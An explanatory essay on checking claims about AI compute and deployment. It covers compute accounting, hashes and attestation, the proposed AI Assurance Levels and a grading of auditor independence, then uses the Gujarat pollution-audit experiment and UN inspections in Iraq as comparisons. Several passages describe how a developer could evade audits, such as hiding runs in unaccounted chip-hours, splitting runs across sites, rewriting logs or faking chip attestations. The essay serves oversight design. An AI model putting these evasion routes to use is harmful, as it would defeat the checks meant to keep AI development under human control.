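# Evidence integrity and auditor independence in checking claims about AI compute and deployment

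## What is claimed, what counts as evidence, and who checks it

Evidence integrity and auditor independence are two conditions for trusting an outside check on an AI developer. Developers and governments make claims about how much computing power they used, what they used it for, and which AI models they run under which safeguards. Outsiders can seldom inspect the machines, so they rely on records, and the party making the claim usually keeps those records and decides who may read them. Evidence has integrity when it is authentic, unaltered since its creation, and complete enough to support the claim. An auditor is independent when no one can influence its findings through its selection, payment, access or ability to publish.

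Take one claim: "this cluster trained no model above a set compute limit." A cluster is a group of AI chips wired together, and compute is the computing work those chips do. The party making the claim is the prover and the party checking it is the verifier. To believe the claim, an auditor would need to see at least:

- how many chips the cluster holds, and whether any arrived or left during the period
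- a log of every job, with its start, its end and the number of chips it occupied
- some proof that the jobs were what the log calls them, for instance by re-execution (running a sample of them again to see whether they give the recorded results)
- a measurement from outside the log, such as the building's power draw, to compare with the log's total
- the saved models that came out of the jobs, because a run that stops just under the limit and resumes a month later under another name is still one model
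- what other clusters the same operator can reach

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divides this work into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier checks that the models came out of the runs as claimed and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that known data centres have no unexplained capacity and that nobody is hiding a data centre elsewhere. Inspecting a cluster cannot rule out a hidden data centre, so a claim about "this cluster" doesn't cover that possibility, and a reader could easily miss that.

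### Compute claims and deployment claims

A compute claim is about the amount, location or purpose of compute. Amounts are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and training a large model can take 10^25 FLOP or more. (FLOP/s measures speed.) A deployment claim is about a model in use: which model answers the public, what safeguards surround it, and which users get which version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives examples, including claims that a safeguard against military use was in place and that automated oversight covered the model while it ran.

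Deployment claims become outdated faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer can change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself, by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. Developers also keep many models at once, including versions for particular customers with different guardrails, so an auditor can be right about the flagship product and learn nothing about a riskier version.

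Both kinds of claim often contain a negative, such as "no model above the limit" or "no customer received the unfiltered version." Supporting a negative claim takes complete records, because a violation could be in whatever is missing, whereas a single good record can be enough to support a positive claim.

The usual way to check a negative compute claim is compute accounting. As Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run at a limit of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the operator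 accounts for 95 percent of the capacity, the rest could supply only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the limit, so the claim holds. But if a third of the capacity is unaccounted for, those 7.2 million chip-hours are enough for a forbidden run, even if every log the auditor checked was genuine.

The sum has weak points. An operator who gets twice as much work out of each chip needs half the hours for the same job, and one who declares a slow, wasteful job can hide another inside it. Baker and colleagues list the problem of estimating how efficiently a declared job could have run as unsolved. Small amounts of unexplained computing can also add up across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. In the example above, ten clusters that each leave 5 percent unexplained would together have room for more than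 the limit.

### What makes a record count as evidence

Authentic evidence comes from the source it names. Suppose the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, stops logging for a week, and an engineer later writes up that week from notes. The file is not an authentic scheduler log, even if the engineer remembers every job, nobody edits the file later, and each handover has a signature.

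Now suppose the log is genuine, but an administrator changes one job's chip count from 8,000 to 800. The job is still listed, and the paperwork correctly names the administrator as the person holding the file that day, so the log fails only the requirement that it be unaltered. If the operator instead hands over genuine, unaltered logs from nine halls of a ten-hall cluster, the evidence fails only the completeness requirement.

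Chain of custody is a documented record of who held the evidence, when, and how they protected it from change. It can fail even when the evidence is complete and genuine. For example, if someone leaves a drive containing the logs in an unlocked office over a weekend, nobody may touch it, but the auditor has no way to convince a sceptic of that.

Some technical tools help with the first two properties. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a company that monitors public web addresses. Of 298 pages whose hash changed between observations, 294 had the same length in bytes, so checking file size would have missed nearly all the changes. A hash doesn't protect a log if the operator holds the only copy of the hash, because anyone who edits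 the log can compute a new one. Designs for tamper-evident compute records therefore give a copy of the hash to another party.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer combines the file with a secret key to produce a code, which anyone can test with the matching public key. A successful test shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not that the contents are true or that the key wasn't stolen. Scher and Thiergart see key theft as the main weakness of chips that report their own location, because someone who extracts a chip's key can fake where it is.

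An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or a chip, that something is true. A manager might attest that the company ran no other training jobs, and a chip might attest to its own identity and the software loaded on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. Scher and Thiergart explain how this could let an outsider test a secret model. Only code that both sides approved would run, neither side would see the other's secrets, and comparing model files would show whether the tested model was also the deployed one. They doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that even a perfect attestation shows only which code ran, not whether the code behaved correctly.

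None of this guarantees that the evidence is complete. The company that monitored web addresses had to exclude 82 of 3,413 because its readings might have been partial. Of those 82 readings, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the maximum its instrument would read. The company could correctly hash a cut-off page, sign the hash and attest to it, but this would provide evidence only about the top of the page.

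### How an audited party can influence its auditor

Developers can check their own claims, and they have the best access to the material. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes internal evaluation as more mature than independent evaluation but unlikely to be sufficient on its own, partly because organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove this problem, because the audited party can influence the auditor in four ways.

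The company being audited can choose a lenient auditor, and it can also pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want fees that never depend on the result, but note that an auditor may still expect its next contract to depend on what it finds. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A specialist auditor could hardly stay below that threshold, because so few companies build the most advanced AI.

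Developers can also influence auditors by controlling access, even when the auditors take no money. Developers currently grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes something damaging may not see the next model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems for an extended period, see more and have more access to lose. Finally, the audited party can control publication by vetoing a report, delaying it or demanding redactions. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these terms in private contracts that the public rarely sees. Readers then cannot tell whether a report had findings removed before release. NTIA treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical for the same reason.

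Independence in fact means that the auditor's judgement is free of these pressures. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would find no reason to doubt it. An auditor can have one without the other. One who owns shares in the developer may write an honest report that nobody believes, and one with no visible tie may be hoping for a job there. Shareholding is a current problem in AI, where many of the qualified experts own shares in the companies they would audit and cannot easily sell them because the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

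An auditor that depends on a government faces different risks from one that depends on a company, which can decline to renew a contract. The government can refuse a visa, classify a finding, or supply the intelligence from which the auditor starts, and it may want a particular answer about a rival. Laws can also restrict access to evidence. China requires security assessments and government approval before "important data" leaves the country, and US export controls can limit what foreign auditors see. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because using them makes politically motivated investigations less likely, but they still expect to need governments at the highest level of scrutiny for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

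### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each a grade for how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; signed statements by management | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
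| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the system's internals; samples of training logs; compute allocation records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; compute accounting; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; tampering in the chip supply chain |
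| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation; short-notice inspections; several audit teams with no shared dependencies | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, down to fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks for mistakes and assumes that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should catch most lies, though Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such a party, for example a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty.

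The claim about the cluster therefore needs at least AAL-3, since an auditor at AAL-2 cannot rule out an undisclosed run. In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, run from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so some of the people proposing the scheme might also carry out the audits.

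### Grading the independence of one audit

An assurance level combines access, time, method and independence into one number. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence separately, from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. Their protocol is for audits of agentic AI (systems that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision), including audits where the auditor also uses such a system.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what AI components auditor and auditee share | Evidence: what tampering would show |
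|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | None; the record is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Edits by the AI system, but not by the operator who keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Later changes by anyone, because the records have signatures and an outside witness |
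| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and an independent route to the data | Fabrication at the source too, for instance because a trusted execution environment made the record |

The substrate axis is less familiar than the others. If an AI system and an AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.1, that is 1 percent when the misses are independent and 10 percent when they coincide perfectly, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Extra auditors of the same kind help little, because n of them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a measurement from other work in which a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent judges.

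The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three axis grades, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved clean report will attack the weakest axis. The evidence axis likewise takes the grade of the weakest record that the auditor's opinion depends on.

Suppose an AI agent assigns jobs to a cluster's chips and compiles the quarterly compute report. The developer hires and pays an outside firm to check the report, so the principal grade is 2. The firm uses its own AI agent, which has another vendor's model and different tools but runs on the same cloud, so the substrate grade is 2. (If the developer had refused to disclose which model its agent runs on, this grade could be at most 1 under the protocol.) The firm bases its opinion on three records. Attested reports from the chips in one hall get a grade of 3. The scheduler log gets a 2 because it is signed and an outside witness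 holds its hashes. The power-meter log gets a 1 because it is stored on the developer's server, where staff could rewrite it. The lowest of these grades sets the evidence grade at 1, which also makes the audit's grade 1.

The firm could drop the meter log and claim a 2 for evidence, but it would then have no independent total to check the scheduler log against. It would be better to have the meter readings signed and witnessed from the start. Neither step would help with a hall that the scheduler log doesn't cover. To address that gap, the protocol requires a separate scope statement for each record that a conclusion depends on, saying whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. Without that statement, a record of any grade can support conclusions only about what was observed.

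Ghanem and Al-Bander want all three grades published because audits with the same overall grade can differ widely. In their numerical model, audits with an overall grade of 1 have between a 0 and 51.6 percent chance of finding the fault they are worst at detecting. The principal axis also fits companies better than states. A regulator auditing a company gets a 3, but a regulator auditing its own government's claim looks more like a second team in the same reporting line.

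The authors also assumed the model's probabilities rather than measuring them. Raising the invented audit's evidence from 1 to 2 lifts the chance of exposing a rewritten log from zero to 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent is the assumed chance that a firm paid by the developer finds the rewriting and doesn't report it.

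## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume how often a client-paid auditor stays silent about what it finds. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues measured something similar at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They sent a second team to repeat readings that pollution auditors had recently filed. When each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as was usual, the auditors reported only about a third as many readings above the legal limits as the second team found. Most of that gap disappeared under a reformed system, which the economists tried at about half of the factories.

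### How the old system worked

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to oversee and too few staff to inspect them. The court therefore required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For each plant in the study, a private firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

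The court set rules to limit conflicts of interest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator had to recertify each team every two years and could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator didn't trust the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

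### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and ran during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. A lottery assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones as a control group.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
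| Fee | Whatever the plant agreed to pay, 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20 percent chance that someone would repeat a reading, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees an audit, depending on accuracy |

For the repeat measurements, called backchecks, staff from engineering colleges went to the same plant, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. In the second year the researchers used the backchecks to set the auditors' pay. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at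 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If the fee is fixed but the plant still chooses its auditor, it can pick a lenient one. If someone else assigns the auditor but nobody checks the work, the plant can offer a bribe. If backchecks are the only change, an auditor who wants the plant's business next year still benefits from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work has a reason to skip it.

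Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The researchers didn't warn the auditors or share the results with the regulator.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the backchecks put 59 percent above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73 percent falling between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings.

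The backchecks found readings spread widely on both sides of the limit, which rules out two ways the auditors' readings could have clustered just below it without anyone making them up. Cleaning chimney gas costs money, so plants might have cleaned it just enough to pass. Or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case real emissions would have clustered below the limit, and the backchecks would have found the same cluster.

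The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found. This would make sense if they weren't measuring, because documenting an unusually clean plant takes work, while a made-up figure just under the limit takes none and is unlikely to attract attention.

A regulator in another field can do the first half of this test without site visits, by plotting the figures companies report and looking for a cluster right next to the threshold. Suppose a law put extra duties on any AI training run above 10^25 FLOP, and most declared runs fell between 0.75 and 1 × 10^25. Developers might be lying, or they might have planned their runs to stay under the threshold, which is legal. The regulator would need an independent estimate of the compute to tell which. The Gujarat experiment also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies train the largest models, so three declarations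 near the threshold could easily be chance. The test would also miss a developer that invented figures with a natural-looking spread.

### How much the new rules helped

Across the eight pollutants compared, backchecks at control plants found 56 percent of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported almost 85 percent. The new rules cut that 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still falling in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of backchecks.

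In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems helps separate the effect of the new rules from the possibility that the better pay attracted better auditors. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. So the false reports came largely from the terms of the job, and replacing the auditors would not have been enough. When the researchers also subtracted the backcheck readings, the estimate for these firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to exclude zero.

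Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants" in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which makes the air result sound firmer than it was. The average also depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

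The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, probably because an honest report changed a plant's behaviour where the plant expected a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was above ten times the limit.

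The new rules made the audit reports more authentic but left the set of reports incomplete. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues see signs that in the control group the dirtiest plants were among them.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor, because for every plant under the new rules the researchers also changed how much the auditor earned, who chose the auditor and whether anyone checked its work. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

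Some evidence hints at what individual parts of the new rules did. Reported pollution at plants under these rules fell gradually during the first year, consistent with the plants getting cleaner. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers also drew a new allocation of auditors that year, and the timing alone cannot rule out other causes. Backchecks also seem to have had some effect of their own. Audit firms that had recently had a control plant backchecked became more accurate at control plants, where they hadn't expected any checks.

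Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked, since an unsupervised auditor can take the extra money and still misreport. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

More checking without better incentives seems to take a lot of work for little result. The same team ran a second experiment alongside the first, in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. According to the project's grant report, reprinted on the website Grantome, the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

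Outside pollution control, the evidence on how payment affects auditors is less conclusive. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the Gujarat result, but the companies were not randomly assigned. The value of a reputation for honesty can also work against the incentive to please a paying client. In separate work, the Gujarat researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge plants more, even under the old system.

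### What Gujarat kept

The regulator put new rules into force across the state in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. Only part of this had happened when 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, published its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). According to the brief, software assigned the auditors and the fees were fixed, but officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements on site. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented full adoption.

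The missing part is the one that revealed the false readings. Without it, the regulator cannot measure its auditors' accuracy or pay them for it. The 80 percent improvement therefore came from the full package over two years, and the statewide scheme may have achieved less.

India has since adopted random assignment of auditors nationally, in rules the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Two law students point out in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that this provision does not address bias when the government owns the audited company.

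### What carries over to AI audits

Some safeguards proposed for AI auditors resemble those that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to publish conflicts of interest, observe cooling-off periods before moving to a company they have audited, and limit the other services they sell to it. They also point to AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires disclosure of financial dependence. These measures may help, but disclosure would have added little in Gujarat, where everyone already knew who paid the auditors. Gujarat also limited auditors to three years with one client and threatened them with loss of certification, but these safeguards were not enough.

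*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, goes further, proposing that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor or pay it from a central fund. This is much closer to what worked in Gujarat, but it would be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and a standard list of pollutants to measure. With only two or three qualified evaluators, a developer could more easily guess which one a lottery would assign. AI auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit audits with high starting costs, but longer assignments also give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

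Backchecks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy for AI compute. A factory emits pollution every working day, so a second auditor with access can measure the same chimney a week later. A training run happens only once. An auditor who arrives a month later can count the chips and read the power meter, but can learn how much power the cluster drew during the run only from records, which the operator usually keeps. Re-execution is the closest equivalent to a backcheck, but it has to start from files that the operator saved, and it cannot reveal a run that the operator left out of the log.

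Claims about a deployed model are easier to backcheck. A second evaluator can put the same questions to the model ten days after the first, without telling the developer. But the developer may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime, so a mismatch would not show that the first evaluator lied unless both could establish which version they had tested.

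## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria: evidence supplied by governments

Gujarat's regulator could impose new audit rules on factories without their owners' consent. Nobody has that authority over governments, so states that want to check one another set up an international inspectorate. It depends on governments for most of its experts, money, equipment and information about where to look, and some of those governments want it to reach a particular conclusion. Inspectors had this problem in Iraq in the 1990s, again in 2003 when governments gave them forged documents about uranium, and later over a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma.

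### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find these weapons and see them destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear part. Many people expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, and it started work without a formal budget.

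UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, reports that governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and paid them. Governments also supplied helicopters, laboratory analysis and satellite pictures that their own experts had interpreted, and the United States provided a U-2 surveillance plane painted in UN colours. UNSCOM's money came from donations and from Iraqi assets that the United States had frozen. From 1996 it also received 0.8 percent of Iraq's revenue from permitted oil sales, which let it pay for some of what it had been borrowing.

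UNSCOM benefited from borrowing experts from governments, because very few people have experience of making chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and in the early years governments lent it their best. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reviewed the results for the Security Council. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions, and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

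But an inspector on loan still has an employer at home. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, told Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post that American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington in 1991 until he stopped them. Such ties could also help the chairman. Charles Duelfer, the American who served as deputy to Ekeus and to his successor, recalled in an interview for the United Nations that he could offer Ekeus an easy connection to parts of the US government.

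### The camera relays

UNSCOM used video cameras to watch weapons plants and research sites, eventually more than 300 of them. At first the cameras recorded onto tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect it. In March 1996, with Iraq's agreement, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained.

According to Gellman's anonymous sources, those technicians worked for US intelligence and had hidden antennas in the relays, some of them near important points in the Iraqi army's communications network. The antennas picked up microwave messages between commanders and their troops. Such messages travel in a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them. UNSCOM had not authorised the operation and got nothing from it.

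UNSCOM's leaders did know about another American operation, which intercepted the radio messages Iraqis used to coordinate hiding weapons material. The United States gave the leaders the parts of those messages that concerned disarmament and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association. One US official told Gellman that American agencies wanted a separate channel because a multinational body might not keep operating as it had.

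Ekeus didn't believe the story of the hidden antennas, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything that didn't belong. US spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny it, although in January a senior official had told reporters that nobody on the UN teams was there as an American agent. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of radio transmission when U-2 planes flew over, which fits Gellman's account but doesn't prove it.

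Even if the account is right, it does not suggest that anyone altered the camera pictures, so the evidence about the weapons sites may have kept its integrity. But the inspectors would have lost the appearance of independence, and any who were secretly working for a government would have lost it in fact. This mattered for access because Iraq had long said that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for its enemies. When the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, Iraq refused to let them back in. Richard Butler, the Australian who then led UNSCOM, reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

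### What UNMOVIC changed

Amorim's panel, which included Duelfer, advised the Security Council to reduce its inspectors' dependence on individual governments. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999) records 11 votes in favour and four abstentions. Three permanent members (China, France and Russia) abstained, so the new commission began without their full support.

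| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid them | UN employees, with a few specialists on loan |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of oil revenue from 1996 | A share of oil revenue from the start |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Sample analysis | Outside teams | Its own screening laboratory and a network of reference laboratories |
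| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for every inspector |

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Under UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), governments could pass intelligence only to the chairman or to a single office, whose head would judge how useful it was. UNMOVIC was not to pass anything back to the governments.

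That last rule is hard to keep. The plan allowed UNMOVIC to ask governments for clarification and to tell them what information would help, but inspectors who ask a government for pictures of a particular factory reveal their interest in it. UNMOVIC also still used American and French surveillance planes, free of charge, and a government helped it encrypt its messages. The commission thought some countries could break the encryption with enough effort, and it chose to focus mainly on keeping its plans from Iraq.

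UNMOVIC lost some expertise because of its independence. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and UNMOVIC estimated that it kept perhaps one third of the experienced people. It had nearly three years to train replacements before Iraq let inspectors in, and it built a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries. A body that had to start inspecting within weeks, as UNSCOM did, could not have prepared this way.

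The inspectors kept poor records under both commissions. Neither commission had planned for the volume of paper, photographs, computer files and physical samples it received. Some documents were misplaced, lost or stolen, and in those cases the inspectors themselves had broken the chain of custody.

Better staffing and funding did not solve the problem of checking a claim that no weapons remain. In 1991 Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons, and the records of how many there were, without telling the inspectors. When it later said that it had none left, it couldn't support this with complete records, and its earlier lies gave inspectors good reason to doubt it. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, but finding nothing at one site was little evidence about the next. Amorim's panel accepted that inspectors can never remove all uncertainty, and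 left governments to decide how much they would tolerate.

### The Niger documents

Although UNMOVIC's rules could limit what governments learned from inspectors, governments still chose what to tell the inspectors. In early 2003 several states gave the IAEA documents about a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. In January President George W. Bush had publicly told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

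The IAEA knew very little about where the documents had been. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003, declassified in 2019), the United States had received them from another government. The United States passed them to the IAEA in February 2003 and said it had doubts about them. A perfect record of every handover after Washington received the documents would have shown only that nobody had altered them since then, not that anyone in Niger's government had written them.

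The IAEA therefore checked whether the documents were authentic. It asked Iraq and Niger about the deal, and both denied it. Iraq thought the story might have started with a visit that one of its officials made to Niger and other African countries in February 1999. The agency then obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents.

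The errors were obvious, if CNN's (2003) unnamed sources were right. One letter bore the supposed signature of Niger's president, which the sources called "childlike" and clearly not his. Another was dated October 2000 but used the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s. The man who signed it as foreign minister had left that office 14 years earlier.

Niger, the accused seller, had supplied the genuine letters for comparison. That matters for the signatures, because Niger could in theory have supplied false specimens. It matters much less for the letterhead and the minister, since anyone could look up who had governed Niger in October 2000. The IAEA also had outside experts review its conclusion, and they agreed.

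On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the documents were not authentic and that "these specific allegations" were therefore unfounded. This finding was limited to those allegations, because showing that a document is forged removes one piece of evidence but doesn't show that the event never happened. ElBaradei promised to follow up any new evidence. His broader conclusion, that nothing indicated a revived nuclear weapons programme, rested on 218 inspections at 141 sites and on separate investigations of the aluminium tubes and magnets that Iraq had tried to buy.

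### A correct finding and a war

ElBaradei announced the finding publicly, and Warrick (2003) reported it in the Washington Post the next morning, in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. Four days after the announcement, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion about the documents.

It did not change American policy. Later that month the US government advised the IAEA and UNMOVIC to withdraw their inspectors from Baghdad, according to remarks by ElBaradei circulated by the United Nations (2003). On 19 March Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, presented a draft inspection programme to the Security Council, although inspections had already stopped. His statement is in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003), under the heading "I Naturally Feel Sadness". The invasion began within hours. American searchers had still found no banned weapons when Pomper and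 Kerr interviewed Blix that June in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group, now under Duelfer, reported that it had found no stockpiles.

The uranium claim was only one part of the case for war, so a government could accept ElBaradei's finding and still favour an invasion. The inspectors also could not yet rule out chemical or biological weapons in Iraq. UNMOVIC later wrote that with more time it could have settled many of the open questions. It listed unity among the Security Council's permanent members as a precondition for effective inspection, and by 2003 they were openly divided.

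### How the OPCW protects a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Much of its evidence is physical, such as soil, concrete, blood or pipe swabs. Its custody rules are meant to produce results that two governments hostile to each other would both have to accept.

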